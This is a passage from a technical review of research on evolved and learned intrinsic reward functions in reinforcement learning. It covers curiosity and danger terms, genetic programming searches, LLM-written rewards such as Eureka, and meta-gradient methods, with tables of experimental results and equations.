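| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

*Worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.*

In the dark room and windy worlds, the comparison agent is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares. An agent with no limitations would probably walk through the dark room and do better, so the best reward there is further from perfect than it appears in the table.

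The rewards also transferred between worlds. The weights found in the dark room scored 0.0782 in the windy world, and those found in the windy world scored 0.0896 in the dark room. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 and 0.0801. One would expect this if the reward compensates for a weakness in the agent rather than a peculiarity of one map, but two small grids with the same learner are weak evidence.

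The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was a Q-learner that divided each joint's angle and speed into k ranges and estimated values from those. The fitness-based reward was −1 per step until the tip crossed the line. The best reward was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, and it helped at every resolution except k = 2, where the value estimates were too coarse for the height term to help. Choosing a better reward often improved performance more than choosing a better k. Height is an intermediate good, like water for the thirsty animal, so this reward has no novelty or danger term.

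### Counting the cost of the search

None of the five experiments adjusted the agent's other settings or counted the computing time spent searching for a reward. Sorg's dissertation leaves both issues to future work. A designer might do just as well by spending that time on deeper planning.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Strong Mitigation*. In their terms, a reward "weakly" mitigates a limitation if it improves the agent at all, and "strongly" mitigates it if the improvement remains after accounting for the processor time used to find the reward. Their agent has two parts that share its processor time. The inner part plans under its current reward function. The outer part keeps trying out reward functions for the inner part, by trial and error or by following a gradient, and judges them by the fitness-based reward. The inner part's reward can therefore change during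 the agent's life. They compared this nested agent with an ordinary planner under the same limit on processor time per decision, with each using the planning settings that worked best for it within that limit. This is much closer to comparing B with E.

In a five-by-three version of the corridors, the nested agent did better when the agents had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and it acted optimally when it planned 11 steps ahead. The pattern was the same in larger worlds when the agents received a model in advance. There, the nested agent did better below roughly 8 milliseconds per decision in a bigger set of corridors, 2 milliseconds in a version with dark rooms, and 4 milliseconds in a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers.

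When the agents learned their own models, the nested agent performed best at every setting tested in both of the larger corridor worlds, partly because rewards for exploring improved the model. All of these agents took a random action one time in ten, so the better reward helped even when the baseline explored randomly. In the hidden-worm comparison, the baseline had no random exploration.

The taxi results were less favourable. No single reward in the set was very useful throughout a trip. The nested agent therefore succeeded only when its outer part learned to pick a different reward for each situation, in effect setting subgoals. That version did poorly when the inner part had to learn its own model, possibly because the inner part's behaviour kept changing while the outer part was learning about it.

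Bratman and colleagues also tested the nested agent on Othello, using a reward that weighted each square of the board. At the same planning settings, the nested agent could take nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary planner. But it played better when both had the same amount of time, because it could play well with much less planning.

Samuelson and Swinkels dealt with a similar objection to their model of evolved tastes, that evolution might improve the agent's beliefs instead. They show that a single rule for interpreting evidence can sometimes be tuned so that one type of decision needs no added taste. But the same rule then fails for other types, so some tastes remain useful in a varied environment even with the best possible rule.

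A special reward therefore still helps after some tuning of the agent, but the benefit depends on how scarce computation is. The 2012 experiments tuned only the amount of planning. Giving the hidden-worm agent a memory of where it has looked, the obvious alternative to curiosity, raised its intake more than any reward did, but required a larger model to learn and plan with.

### A remedy for which limitation?

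If a novelty term compensates for a limitation in the agent, a danger term presumably does too. An agent that could foresee every injury and plan around it would gain nothing from an inborn fear of snakes, because the fitness-based reward already accounts for the harm an injury does. A danger term is therefore favoured only if the environment contains a hazard and the agent deals with it badly in some way that a penalty can correct.

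One of Sorg's experiments, based on the old computer game Hunt the Wumpus, has deadly hazards but an agent that understands them. The agent explores a cave of sixteen squares with a man-eating beast, and each square has a 20 per cent chance of holding a fatal pit. The agent can smell the beast or feel the draught of a pit from a neighbouring square, and it has one arrow. Killing the beast earns 1 point, dying earns nothing, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent has only one life in each cave, so it can't learn from dying. But it knows the true odds of every arrangement of pits and beast, and it updates them correctly as it explores.

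This agent is limited because it plans as though it will never learn anything more, so its plans give no value to gathering information. Sorg added a bonus for actions whose results the agent was most uncertain about and searched for the best weight for it. The average score rose from 0.266 to 0.508. With bonuses based only on how often the agent had tried an action, the score reached about 0.29. When Sorg made such a bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe, useless actions such as turning in circles.

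A reward for curiosity was therefore valuable even in a deadly cave. The agent needed no separate penalty to make it wary of pits, because its plans already included the correct chance of falling into one. But Sorg did not search for such a penalty, so a small one might have helped an agent that planned this crudely.

Samuelson and Swinkels describe the opposite case, an animal that misjudges a hazard and has no safe way to find out. They ask why people fear snakes but not mushrooms, when both can kill and both can be good to eat. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and makes the eater very ill the rest of the time. The mushroom is twice as dangerous each time, but an animal that wrongly believes it safe almost always discovers the mistake at the first meal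 and survives. If the animal makes the same mistake about the swamp, it learns almost nothing from each quiet crossing, and after 1,000 crossings it has a 63 per cent chance of having died. Evolution should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when the animal has reason to think a particular swamp is safe.

By this argument, a danger term makes up for an agent's inability to learn about a hazard in time. None of the foraging experiments could test this. The five by Sorg and colleagues contain nothing that injures the agent. The larger corridors in the 2012 work do have pits, but falling into one only moves the agent to a random square in the top row. No feature in the reward function identifies a pit, so the search could not produce a reward function that penalised approaching one.

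## Reward functions written as programs

In the corridor experiments, the researchers chose the features that a reward function could use, and the search only set the weights on those features. A search over programs is less restricted because each candidate reward function is a short piece of code that the search can rewrite. Researchers still choose the code's inputs, so a penalty for approaching a hazard can emerge only if some input carries information about the hazard.

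### Breeding rewards for the thirsty animal

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) returns to the thirsty animal's grid, under the name Hungry-Thirsty. Genetic programming imitates natural selection. The computer generates a population of random programs, scores each one and keeps the best. It makes the next generation from these by changing a random piece of a program (mutation) or replacing a piece of one program with a piece of another (crossover). The cycle then repeats with the new programs.

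The researchers searched for reward functions using PushGP, a system that can in principle search over every computable function. Each program takes the agent's current situation as input and outputs a reward. The program's score is the agent's average lifetime fitness over the twelve possible arrangements of food and water.

A companion abstract, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), compared several sets of inputs to the programs. When the programs received only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward outperformed the best one from the brute-force search of 2009. Adding the agent's position made the result slightly better. The extra inputs slowed the search at first, but it caught up at around the tenth generation and then stayed ahead. Niekum also tested two or four "distractor" inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4 that had nothing to do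 with food or water. These slowed progress relatively little, which is encouraging for more realistic worlds, where the sign of a hazard would be one input among many irrelevant ones.

A program that depends only on hunger and thirst, however elaborate, amounts to a table of four numbers, like those Singh and colleagues had already searched. The improvement with two inputs therefore has little to do with using programs. Niekum attributes it to a finer choice of numbers, since the brute-force search could try only a few values for each entry. The evolved program almost certainly penalises thirst, as the best reward functions of 2009 did.

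Food and water are always in corners, so a program could use position to make corners more attractive than the middle of the grid, even though no single corner is worth visiting in every life. The small gain from position probably comes from a regularity like this.

Niekum and colleagues expect a search over rewards to be especially useful in three settings. The first is a varied set of environments, where the reward can capture what they have in common. The second is an environment that changes during the agent's life. The agent's value estimates then go out of date, but a reward for something still useful can guide it while it relearns. The third is a short life, which leaves the agent little time to discover what leads to food. William Langdon, who catalogued the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the gain was statistically significant but seemed slight when the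 world stayed the same, and was larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. The boxes experiment fits this pattern, because the reward for play made a clear difference when food appeared halfway through life.

Neither a novelty term nor a danger term could have evolved on this grid. The programs had no record of the agent's past, so they could not recognise a new experience, and the grid contained nothing harmful to detect.

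### Signals that resemble emotions

Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva gave the search more information, including the agent's history. They were interested in appraisal theories of emotion, according to which emotions arise when a person evaluates a situation for qualities such as novelty, pleasantness and how well they can cope with it.

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, first built four such evaluations into the reward function by hand and searched for the best weights. In several foraging tasks, the resulting agents did better than agents rewarded only for the goal, particularly when they could perceive little of their surroundings. The researchers took the features from emotion theory, so the result could not show whether a search would find similar ones without that guidance.

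*Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016) summarises their genetic-programming study, which removed the guidance. The programs could combine quantities such as the number of times the agent had visited a state, its estimate of an action's value, and its perceived distance from its goal. The agents hunted prey on grids that exposed the limits of their perception. In one task, a fence became harder to cross each time the agent crossed it, and in another, the value of the prey changed with the season. Fitness was the total amount of prey caught. The researchers reduced the fittest reward functions to five signals.

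| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The extrinsic reward the agent expects from an action |
| Value | The long-term reward the agent expects after the action |
| Advantage | How good the action is compared with the best one available |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state |
| Novelty | How new a state is to the agent, with the sign reversed |

The last signal can serve as a novelty term, but its sign is reversed, so an agent seeks out new places only if the signal's weight is negative and prefers familiar ones if it is positive. The value and advantage signals are more unusual because they feed the agent's own learned estimates back into its reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis allow for this in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, where a reward may depend on parts of the learner itself, such as its memory or predictions.

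Sequeira and colleagues then tried the five signals in larger worlds based on the video game Pac-Man. They drew weights at random and kept the best combination, which guided the agents better than the extrinsic reward did. They also compared the signals with the main dimensions of appraisal theory and found several correspondences. These correspondences are not very strong evidence that emotions are the best complement to perception. The inputs were quantities such as familiarity and expected value, which reinforcement-learning algorithms and emotion theories both use, and the comparison with emotions came after the search.

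The comparison largely leaves out fear. Fitness in the foraging tasks counted only prey, so a danger could affect it only by reducing the agent's food. Some of the Pac-Man worlds contained a ghost that made it hard to reach the central square, but the signals had evolved in worlds without ghosts, and none of the five identifies a ghost or any other kind of object. An agent could learn to avoid the ghost after bad experiences lowered its value estimates, and the value signal might even strengthen that avoidance, but the reward function would still have no danger term.

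### Searching for curiosity itself

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses more powerful programs, which can contain neural networks that go on learning throughout the agent's life. The paper hypothesises that evolution found curiosity because it encourages exploration early in life, which is useful later. To imitate this, the researchers placed a "curiosity module" between the agent and its environment. The module receives the true reward r and replaces it with its own, which is the only reward the agent gets. The search is for the module that leads the agent to collect the most true reward over a lifetime of T steps, averaged over environments. This is the optimal reward problem with the true reward as the measure of fitness. The agent learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method for training a neural network to choose actions,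 and the PPO settings stay fixed.

Each module consists of two programs. The first computes an intrinsic reward i from the previous state, the action and the new state. The second combines i with the true reward and the fraction of the lifetime that has passed. The first program is a small network of operations, such as running a state through a neural network, storing a value in memory, measuring the distance between two outputs, or training a network to reduce some quantity.

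These operations can express several earlier curiosity methods. In random network distillation, for instance, one network keeps its random initial weights and another learns to copy its output. The reward is the difference between their outputs. This difference is large for states the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as the agent revisits them, so the reward acts as a novelty term.

The researchers allowed at most seven operations per program, which still left a huge number of candidates. They removed duplicates by feeding pairs of programs the same fake data and checking whether the outputs matched. They also removed programs whose networks could minimise their training error while ignoring the input, since such networks learn nothing about the world. About 52,000 programs remained.

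Testing all of these programs in difficult environments would have taken decades of processor time, so the first round used a simple room on a grid, where an agent lived for 2,500 steps. The researchers also predicted each program's score from how often it used each operation. The correlation between predicted and real scores was only 0.54, but that was enough to decide which programs to try first. They tested 26,000, which they estimated would include 88 per cent of the top 1 per cent, and stopped any run that fell too far behind the leaders. The round took the equivalent of 13 days on a single graphics chip. Only about 0.5 per cent of the programs were clearly better than the rest.

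Thirteen of the sixteen best programs were versions of one simple idea called FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition). A network learns to predict the agent's last action from the state the agent has just reached. The reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the old state and the new one. Since the network gradually learns to imitate the agent's behaviour, the agent is in effect rewarded for moving between situations in which it tends to act differently.

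The other three were versions of a more complicated program. An untrained network gives each state a random code, and two other networks learn to translate forward in time and back. The program sends both the old state and the new state through this round trip and rewards the agent for the distance between the results. According to Alet and colleagues, this distance is large when the agent has moved to a very different state or when the translation fails, which happens most in unvisited places. They suspect that people had overlooked FAST because it seemed too simple to work, and would have struggled to design the other program.

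The complicated program contains a novelty term, but FAST does not quite fit the definition because it does not give the agent more reward for reaching a new place or one it has not visited for a long time. A search for rewards that produce exploration can therefore succeed with one that responds to something else.

The first round is weak evidence that curiosity emerges when fitness measures something other than exploration, because each program's score in that round was the number of different squares the agent visited. The results in other environments are more informative because the agents there had a task to perform.

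Alet and colleagues tested the best 2,000 programs on two such tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up the two-jointed arm that Sorg and colleagues had also used. Of the programs that had visited more than 400 squares in the first round, over 90 per cent also did well on both tasks. The researchers then tested the best sixteen on two simulated robots, the four-legged "ant" and the one-legged "hopper", over 500,000 steps. On the hopper, the programs' average score was between 589 and 651, compared with 628 to 693 for three published methods and 319 to 525 for simple baselines such as a constant or random bonus. Each range extends one standard deviation either side of the mean. Results on the ant were similar. The evolved programs were thus better than the published methods on the swinging arm and about as good on the robots, although the researchers ran each program only twice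 per robot.

All these tasks used the same rule for combining the intrinsic reward with the true one. A separate search over 2,500 candidates found it on the spacecraft task:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t + (t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t}$$

At the start of life, when t = 0, this equals $i_t$, and the agent ignores the true reward. As t approaches T, it becomes almost equal to $r_t$, provided $i_t$ is small. The agent is therefore most curious when young and becomes less so with age, as the paper's hypothesis would predict. This rule would work poorly in the corridors, where the agent has to keep exploring for its whole life.

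The search could not have produced a danger term, even though the spacecraft can crash and the hopper can fall. The state that the program receives includes the information needed to foresee a crash, such as height and speed. But FAST was able to move from a grid to a robot because the same program works with both images and joint angles, which means that it handles each state as a whole and cannot single out height or speed. Its networks also start with random weights, so it has no inborn aversion to anything in particular. The networks cannot learn later what is harmful, because the program that computes the intrinsic reward never receives the true reward.

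The combining rule gives young agents little reason to avoid harm, because a penalty for crashing barely affects their reward early on. Performance was averaged over all episodes, so early crashes did count against the rule, but apparently not enough to outweigh the benefit of exploring. A crash ended only the episode. If it had ended the agent's life, a rule that ignored early crashes would have done much worse.

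### Language models that write rewards

A large language model, trained on human text and code, can start with a sensible guess at a reward function, whereas genetic programming starts with random code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code. It writes 16 reward functions, and a separate PPO learner trains with each one that runs. A fitness function supplied with the task scores the trained robots. GPT-4 then receives the best reward, with a report on how the value of each component changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers run five searches per task, producing 400 candidate rewards.

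For example, the first version of a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand had one component for bringing the object toward the target orientation and another for the distance between the fingertips and the object. A revision changed a constant, rewrote the distance component so that it could not exceed 1, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. A search over the weights of fixed features could have changed the constant but not added the penalty.

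Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. The evolved reward matched or beat the one written by the task's designers on 24 of them, and the average improvement was 52 per cent. The learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured those rewards. Without the report on the reward's components, scores on one group of tasks fell by an average of 28.6 per cent. Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that worked much better were negatively correlated with them.

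*Eureka* uses Singh and colleagues' definition of the problem and the same objective, except that fitness covers only the policy that training produces, not the agent's whole history. Ma and colleagues score the best of ten policy snapshots taken during training, so a robot's falls while learning don't lower its fitness. Their search also handles one task at a time, so it doesn't favor rewards that capture what many environments have in common.

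It is less clear how much of the success comes from evolution. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, and concluded that the evolutionary search was indispensable. But a revision can take more computation than a first attempt, because the model must also process long reports and earlier code. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compares methods by the amount of text the models process, and finds that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the text. If that also holds for reward functions, much of the success comes from the model's existing knowledge.

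Most recent research tries to improve the language model's search for reward functions. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) points out that earlier methods fix in advance which past candidates the model sees. *Eureka* shows it only the best of the last batch, while the later REvolve keeps a population and applies mutation and crossover, much as Niekum and colleagues did. The 2026 paper replaces these fixed rules with an agentic search and compares it with the older methods at equal numbers of candidates, 72 for locomotion tasks and 128 for others. *$R^2E$* (2026) instead runs several copies of the model in parallel and gives them different roles, so that part of the search can explore while the rest refines what already works.

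*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) changes the problem more fundamentally, because no person supplies the fitness function. Its system, LEARN-Opt, has the same formal objective as the optimal reward problem, but a language model devises both the rewards and the measures of success from a written description of the robot and its goal. The results were as good as *Eureka*'s or better, and cheap models could find rewards as good as those from larger ones. However, the average candidate failed, so the system needed several runs to find a good one. LEARN-Opt also lacks the independent measure of success that the optimal reward problem relies on. If the description leaves out a hazard and the model does not include a measure of the damage, nothing in the search favors a careful robot.

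### Where the caution comes from

Robots can fall or drop things in many of these tasks, and the model can use variables from the environment's code, such as position and speed. So unlike the programs of Alet and colleagues, these rewards can contain a danger term. But a danger term in the winning code would be weaker evidence about evolution than one that emerged from random programs. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what breaks robots and hurts people, and it may add a penalty because human engineers usually do.

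In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, caution came from human feedback rather than from the automatic search. People watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described in words what it should do differently, and the model revised the reward accordingly. The robot ended up with a safer, steadier gait and ran a little slower. A large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the robot trained with the best reward from the automatic search. The fitness function used in that search did not reward stability, so the search did not favor giving up speed for it.

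*EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to evolve rewards for a robot that has to find its way among people without hitting them. The search uses human knowledge from the outset, because it starts from a simplified version of a reward that researchers had written for CrowdNav++, an earlier system for navigating crowds. It first screens candidates with a correlation score, then trains robots with the survivors and gives the language model several measures of their performance. Evolution can adjust or discard any part of the human reward, so if a penalty for getting close to people remains at the end, it has at least survived selection. To test whether the penalty improves fitness, a researcher could delete it from the winning code, train the robot again and see whether it does worse. Starting the search with no such penalty, and with a model that knew nothing about collisions, would show whether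 selection could have found it unaided.

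## Rewards learned by gradient: curiosity and avoidance together

A search over programs scores each finished reward function, then relies on guesswork to change it. A gradient removes much of that guesswork by giving, for each adjustable number in the reward function, the direction and rate at which fitness would change if that number rose slightly. Researchers can then improve a reward function with thousands of such numbers, such as a neural network, in many small steps.

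### Following a change in reward through to fitness

A change in the internal reward affects fitness only by changing what the agent does. Let η stand for the reward function's adjustable numbers and θ for those of the agent's policy. The agent first updates its policy on the internal reward, which moves θ to a new value θ′. The changed policy then earns a different outside return J. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two effects:

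$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta'}\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and only the right-hand one adds a point to fitness. The agent chooses that door with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ = 0, and receives an internal reward of η when it does. Starting from θ = 0, one policy update with a step size of 0.8 changes θ by 0.8 × η/4, or 0.2η. Near θ = 0, the probability of choosing the right-hand door rises by a quarter of any increase in θ. Raising η by 1 therefore raises expected fitness by about 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so η should go up. Researchers call the derivative of expected fitness with respect to η a meta-gradient, because computing it involves differentiating through the agent's learning update.

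Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used the chain rule on agents that plan. Such an agent looks a few steps ahead in its model of the world, adds up the internal reward along each plan and usually takes the action with the highest total. The reward therefore affects behaviour through planning instead of through policy updates. The agent can work out this effect while it plans, because raising the weight on a feature raises the score of every plan that encounters the feature. The method, PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), adjusts the weights after every step:

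$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \frac{\nabla_\eta\,\mu(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \alpha\, r_{t+1}\, z_{t+1}$$

Here μ(a_t) is the probability of the action the agent took, and r is the designer's reward. The quantity z is a fading record of the weight changes that would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. When the agent eats a worm, the weights move in the direction recorded in z. Under certain conditions the weights provably settle, typically at a local optimum, where no small change would improve them.

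Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the worm corridors. The reward started as one point per worm, with no weight on how recently the agent had visited a place or acted there. Agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead ate more when PGRD adjusted their reward than when it stayed fixed. With PGRD, those that planned three to five steps ahead ate at the best possible rate. The improvement almost certainly came from the recency weights, so PGRD seems to have added a novelty term to the reward within a single life. When the worm was hidden, planning helped agents with the adjusted reward but hurt those with the fixed reward.

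In another test, the agent's model left out the walls between the corridors. Sorg and colleagues gave this agent a separately adjustable reward for every action in every situation. It still learned to forage optimally, though it took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. A reward that flexible can specify the whole policy, so this result is weaker evidence for a useful general drive than the recency result.

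### From planners to learners

Most modern agents learn a policy instead of planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived a meta-gradient for them. Their agent contains a policy network and a separate network that produces an intrinsic reward. The policy learns from the outside reward plus λ times the intrinsic one:

$$\theta' - \theta = \alpha\,\big(G_t^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,G_t^{\text{int}}\big)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}$$

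The two G terms are the discounted totals of outside and intrinsic reward from step t onward, and the update makes actions followed by a high combined total more likely. The reward network then changes so as to raise the outside reward alone. Its parameters η enter the update only through the intrinsic total, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha\lambda\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}\,\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

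Multiplying this by the effect of θ′ on the outside return completes the chain. If making an action more likely would have raised the outside return, the network increases the intrinsic reward that follows the action. Instead of running a new episode to measure the changed policy's return, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old one and reweight its actions by how likely the changed policy is to take them.

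Agents with the learned reward outscored ordinary agents on all 15 Atari video games, and by more than 10 per cent on nine. But Zheng and colleagues plotted the best results from a search over the reward network's settings, while the ordinary agents kept their defaults, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. They also tested five simulated robots, which received their outside reward only once every 20 steps, and did no tuning for individual tasks. The learned reward helped four of the robots and hurt the four-legged "ant". Three of the five did about as well when the policy was trained on the learned reward alone, so the network had captured much of the task.

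Zheng and colleagues also tried a constant bonus for every step of a game, which gives an agent a general reason to stay alive. The learned reward did better than this bonus on 13 of the 15 games. Avoidance of particular threats might explain part of the difference, but the researchers analysed only how the reward varied across actions and over time, so we can't tell whether it responded to hazards.

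The 2018 reward could not contain a novelty term of the usual kind, because the network's input was only the last few frames of the game and the chosen action, with no record of what the agent had met before. The gradient measured only how one policy update changed the return within an episode, so it left out any benefit a discovery would bring ten episodes later.

### Rewarding a whole life

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, removed both restrictions. Their objective is the optimal reward problem with the lifetime return as fitness:

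$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\;\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\eta(\tau|\theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

Each life begins with a random policy θ₀ and a task 𝒯 drawn from a distribution, and only the reward parameters η carry over from one life to the next. The agent lives through many episodes and learns only from the intrinsic reward, so its history τ depends on η. The lifetime return is the sum of the outside reward r over all T steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step in the experiments.

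The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs. Those inputs cover everything that has happened in the agent's life, including outside rewards and the ends of episodes. The function can therefore reward the agent for visiting a place that is new to it, or stop rewarding those visits after a discovery.

For this objective, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t^{\text{life}}\cdot\frac{\nabla_{\theta_t}\,\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t|s_t)}\cdot\frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta}\,\right]$$

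The last factor is the difficulty. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, and η influences every one of them. Tracing its influence through them all is infeasible, so Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five updates. On its own, this would make the search short-sighted again. They therefore trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to predict how much outside reward the rest of the life will bring:

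$$G_t^{\text{life}} \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V(\tau_{t+n})$$

The first part is the reward collected over the next n steps, and the prediction estimates all the reward after that. The search can then credit an action for benefits that arrive much later. The correction is only partial, because the gradient still omits how a reward given now affects the policy more than five updates later.

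The researchers ran 64 lives at a time and adjusted the reward network 200,000 times. For their shortest-lived agents, this is at least half a million lives, enough to make comparisons with evolution reasonable.

They then used the learned reward to train new agents in four small grid worlds and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Two of the four baselines used the outside reward alone, one to maximize the episode return and the other to maximize the lifetime return. The third added a bonus for rarely visited states, and the fourth added a standard curiosity reward based on prediction error. The learned reward had an advantage over all four because none of them carried anything over from earlier lives.

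In Empty Rooms, the agent searches four connected rooms for an invisible goal. The goal stays in one place for a life of 200 episodes and is somewhere else in the next. The learned reward led agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, then led them straight back to it in later episodes. It worked better than the outside reward or the bonus for rare states. Both hand-designed bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

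Through training over many lives, the reward network acquired a novelty term that switches off after the agent first reaches the goal. There is only one goal here and it stays in place, so further exploration is useless. In the hidden-worm corridors, curiosity had to last for life because the food kept moving.

### Three objects, one worth avoiding

In the second world, Random ABC, the search produced both curiosity and avoidance. The world is a five-by-five grid room containing objects A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and a life has 50 episodes. Each object's value is drawn uniformly from a fixed range at the start of a life and stays the same until the life ends.

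| Object | Range of values | Average value | Chance of being the best object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | 0 | 37.5% |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | 0% |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

An agent that knows only these ranges and has a single episode should choose C, which averages 0.25. A averages 0, so trying it means giving up that 0.25. But over several episodes, the agent can keep choosing A if it turns out to be good and drop it if it turns out to be bad.

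The value of this knowledge is easy to calculate. If C is worth c, A beats it with probability (1 − c)/2, and by (1 − c)/2 on average when it does. Knowing both values therefore adds (1 − c)²/4 per episode. Averaged over the possible values of c, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,C)] = \frac14 + 2\int_0^{1/2}\frac{(1-c)^2}{4}\,dc = \frac14 + \frac{7}{48} \approx 0.396$$

An agent that knows both values earns about 0.396 per episode instead of 0.25. Within two more episodes, the extra 0.146 per episode makes up for the reward lost by trying A, and a life has 50 episodes.

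| Plan for a life of 50 episodes | Average total |
|---|---|
| Always go to C | 12.5 |
| Try A, then C, then keep to the better one | 19.25 |
| Try A, B and C, then keep to the best one | 18.6 |

Trying B can only lower the total. B's highest possible value is 0, which is C's lowest, so nothing the agent could learn about B would change its later choices.

Agents with the learned reward came close to the second plan, which Zheng and colleagues also programmed by hand for comparison. Skipping C whenever A turns out to be worth more than 0.5 would improve that plan slightly. In one life they examined, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The reward favoured A in the first episode. In the second, it favoured C, or A if the agent had already gone to C. From the third episode on, it favoured A. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

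The learned reward encouraged exploration only where the result could improve later choices, rather than rewarding uncertainty itself. B's value is exactly as uncertain as C's, since both ranges are half a point wide, and a simple bonus for new experiences would reward a first visit to B just as it would a first visit to A.

The learned reward leads every new agent to try A, even though the agent can lose a full point there, twice the most it can lose from B, and A turns out worse than B in 37.5 per cent of lives. The learned reward therefore does not encode a general dislike of risk. B differs from A in that it can never benefit the agent.

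The loss the agent avoids at B is therefore known and survivable. B's range is the same in every life, so the search could learn from many earlier lives that B never gives a positive reward. Reaching B loses the agent at most half a point and ends only the episode, and the agent starts the next one unharmed, with the same prospects. The same is true after a bad result from A, and the calculation above depends on this. If A could kill the agent, trying it once might lose the agent every remaining episode as well as a point. Random ABC can't show whether a search would then select fear of A.

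It is also unclear whether the penalty on B counts as a danger term, which has to apply before the harm occurs. Zheng and colleagues report the total intrinsic reward along a path to B, including the final step onto it. The reward network takes the outside reward for that step as input, so it could just be passing on the loss, like pain at the moment of a bite. Reporting the intrinsic reward for each step would show whether the agent is penalised for approaching B.

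### Keys, reversals and the importance of memory

Key-Box replaces the objects with locked boxes, whose values come from the same ranges. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open any of them. The key itself is worth nothing, so it is an intermediate good, like water for the thirsty animal. The agent, key and boxes start in random places, which makes more than three billion states possible. Agents trained on the outside reward did not learn to open a box in lives of 5,000 episodes, whereas agents with the learned reward explored the boxes almost optimally.

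In the fourth world, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes, while B is always worth −0.5. An agent that keeps going to its old favourite after a swap gets 2 points less per episode than it could. Agents with the learned reward recovered from swaps much faster than the baselines. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual choice, which made its behaviour more random and easier to change. This is a kind of wariness toward something that is still good, and it presumably depends on the swaps coming at regular intervals.

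Zheng and colleagues removed parts of their method to test which ones mattered. When the reward network received only the current step instead of the agent's history, performance fell in all four worlds. Without a memory, the reward could not depend on whether a place was new or whether the agent had already tried A.

Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return as the measure of fitness hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal is rewarded in the same episode. In Random ABC, a single trip to A is worth 0 on average and a trip to C is worth 0.25, so a search based on episode return would not favour A. Even with the lifetime return, curiosity about A would be worthwhile only in a life of at least three episodes. Over two episodes, trying A and then making the better choice would earn 0.39 on average, compared with 0.5 for going to C twice. Over three,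 it would earn 0.78, compared with 0.75 for always going to C. B is worth avoiding however long the life is.

### Rewards and policies as carriers of knowledge

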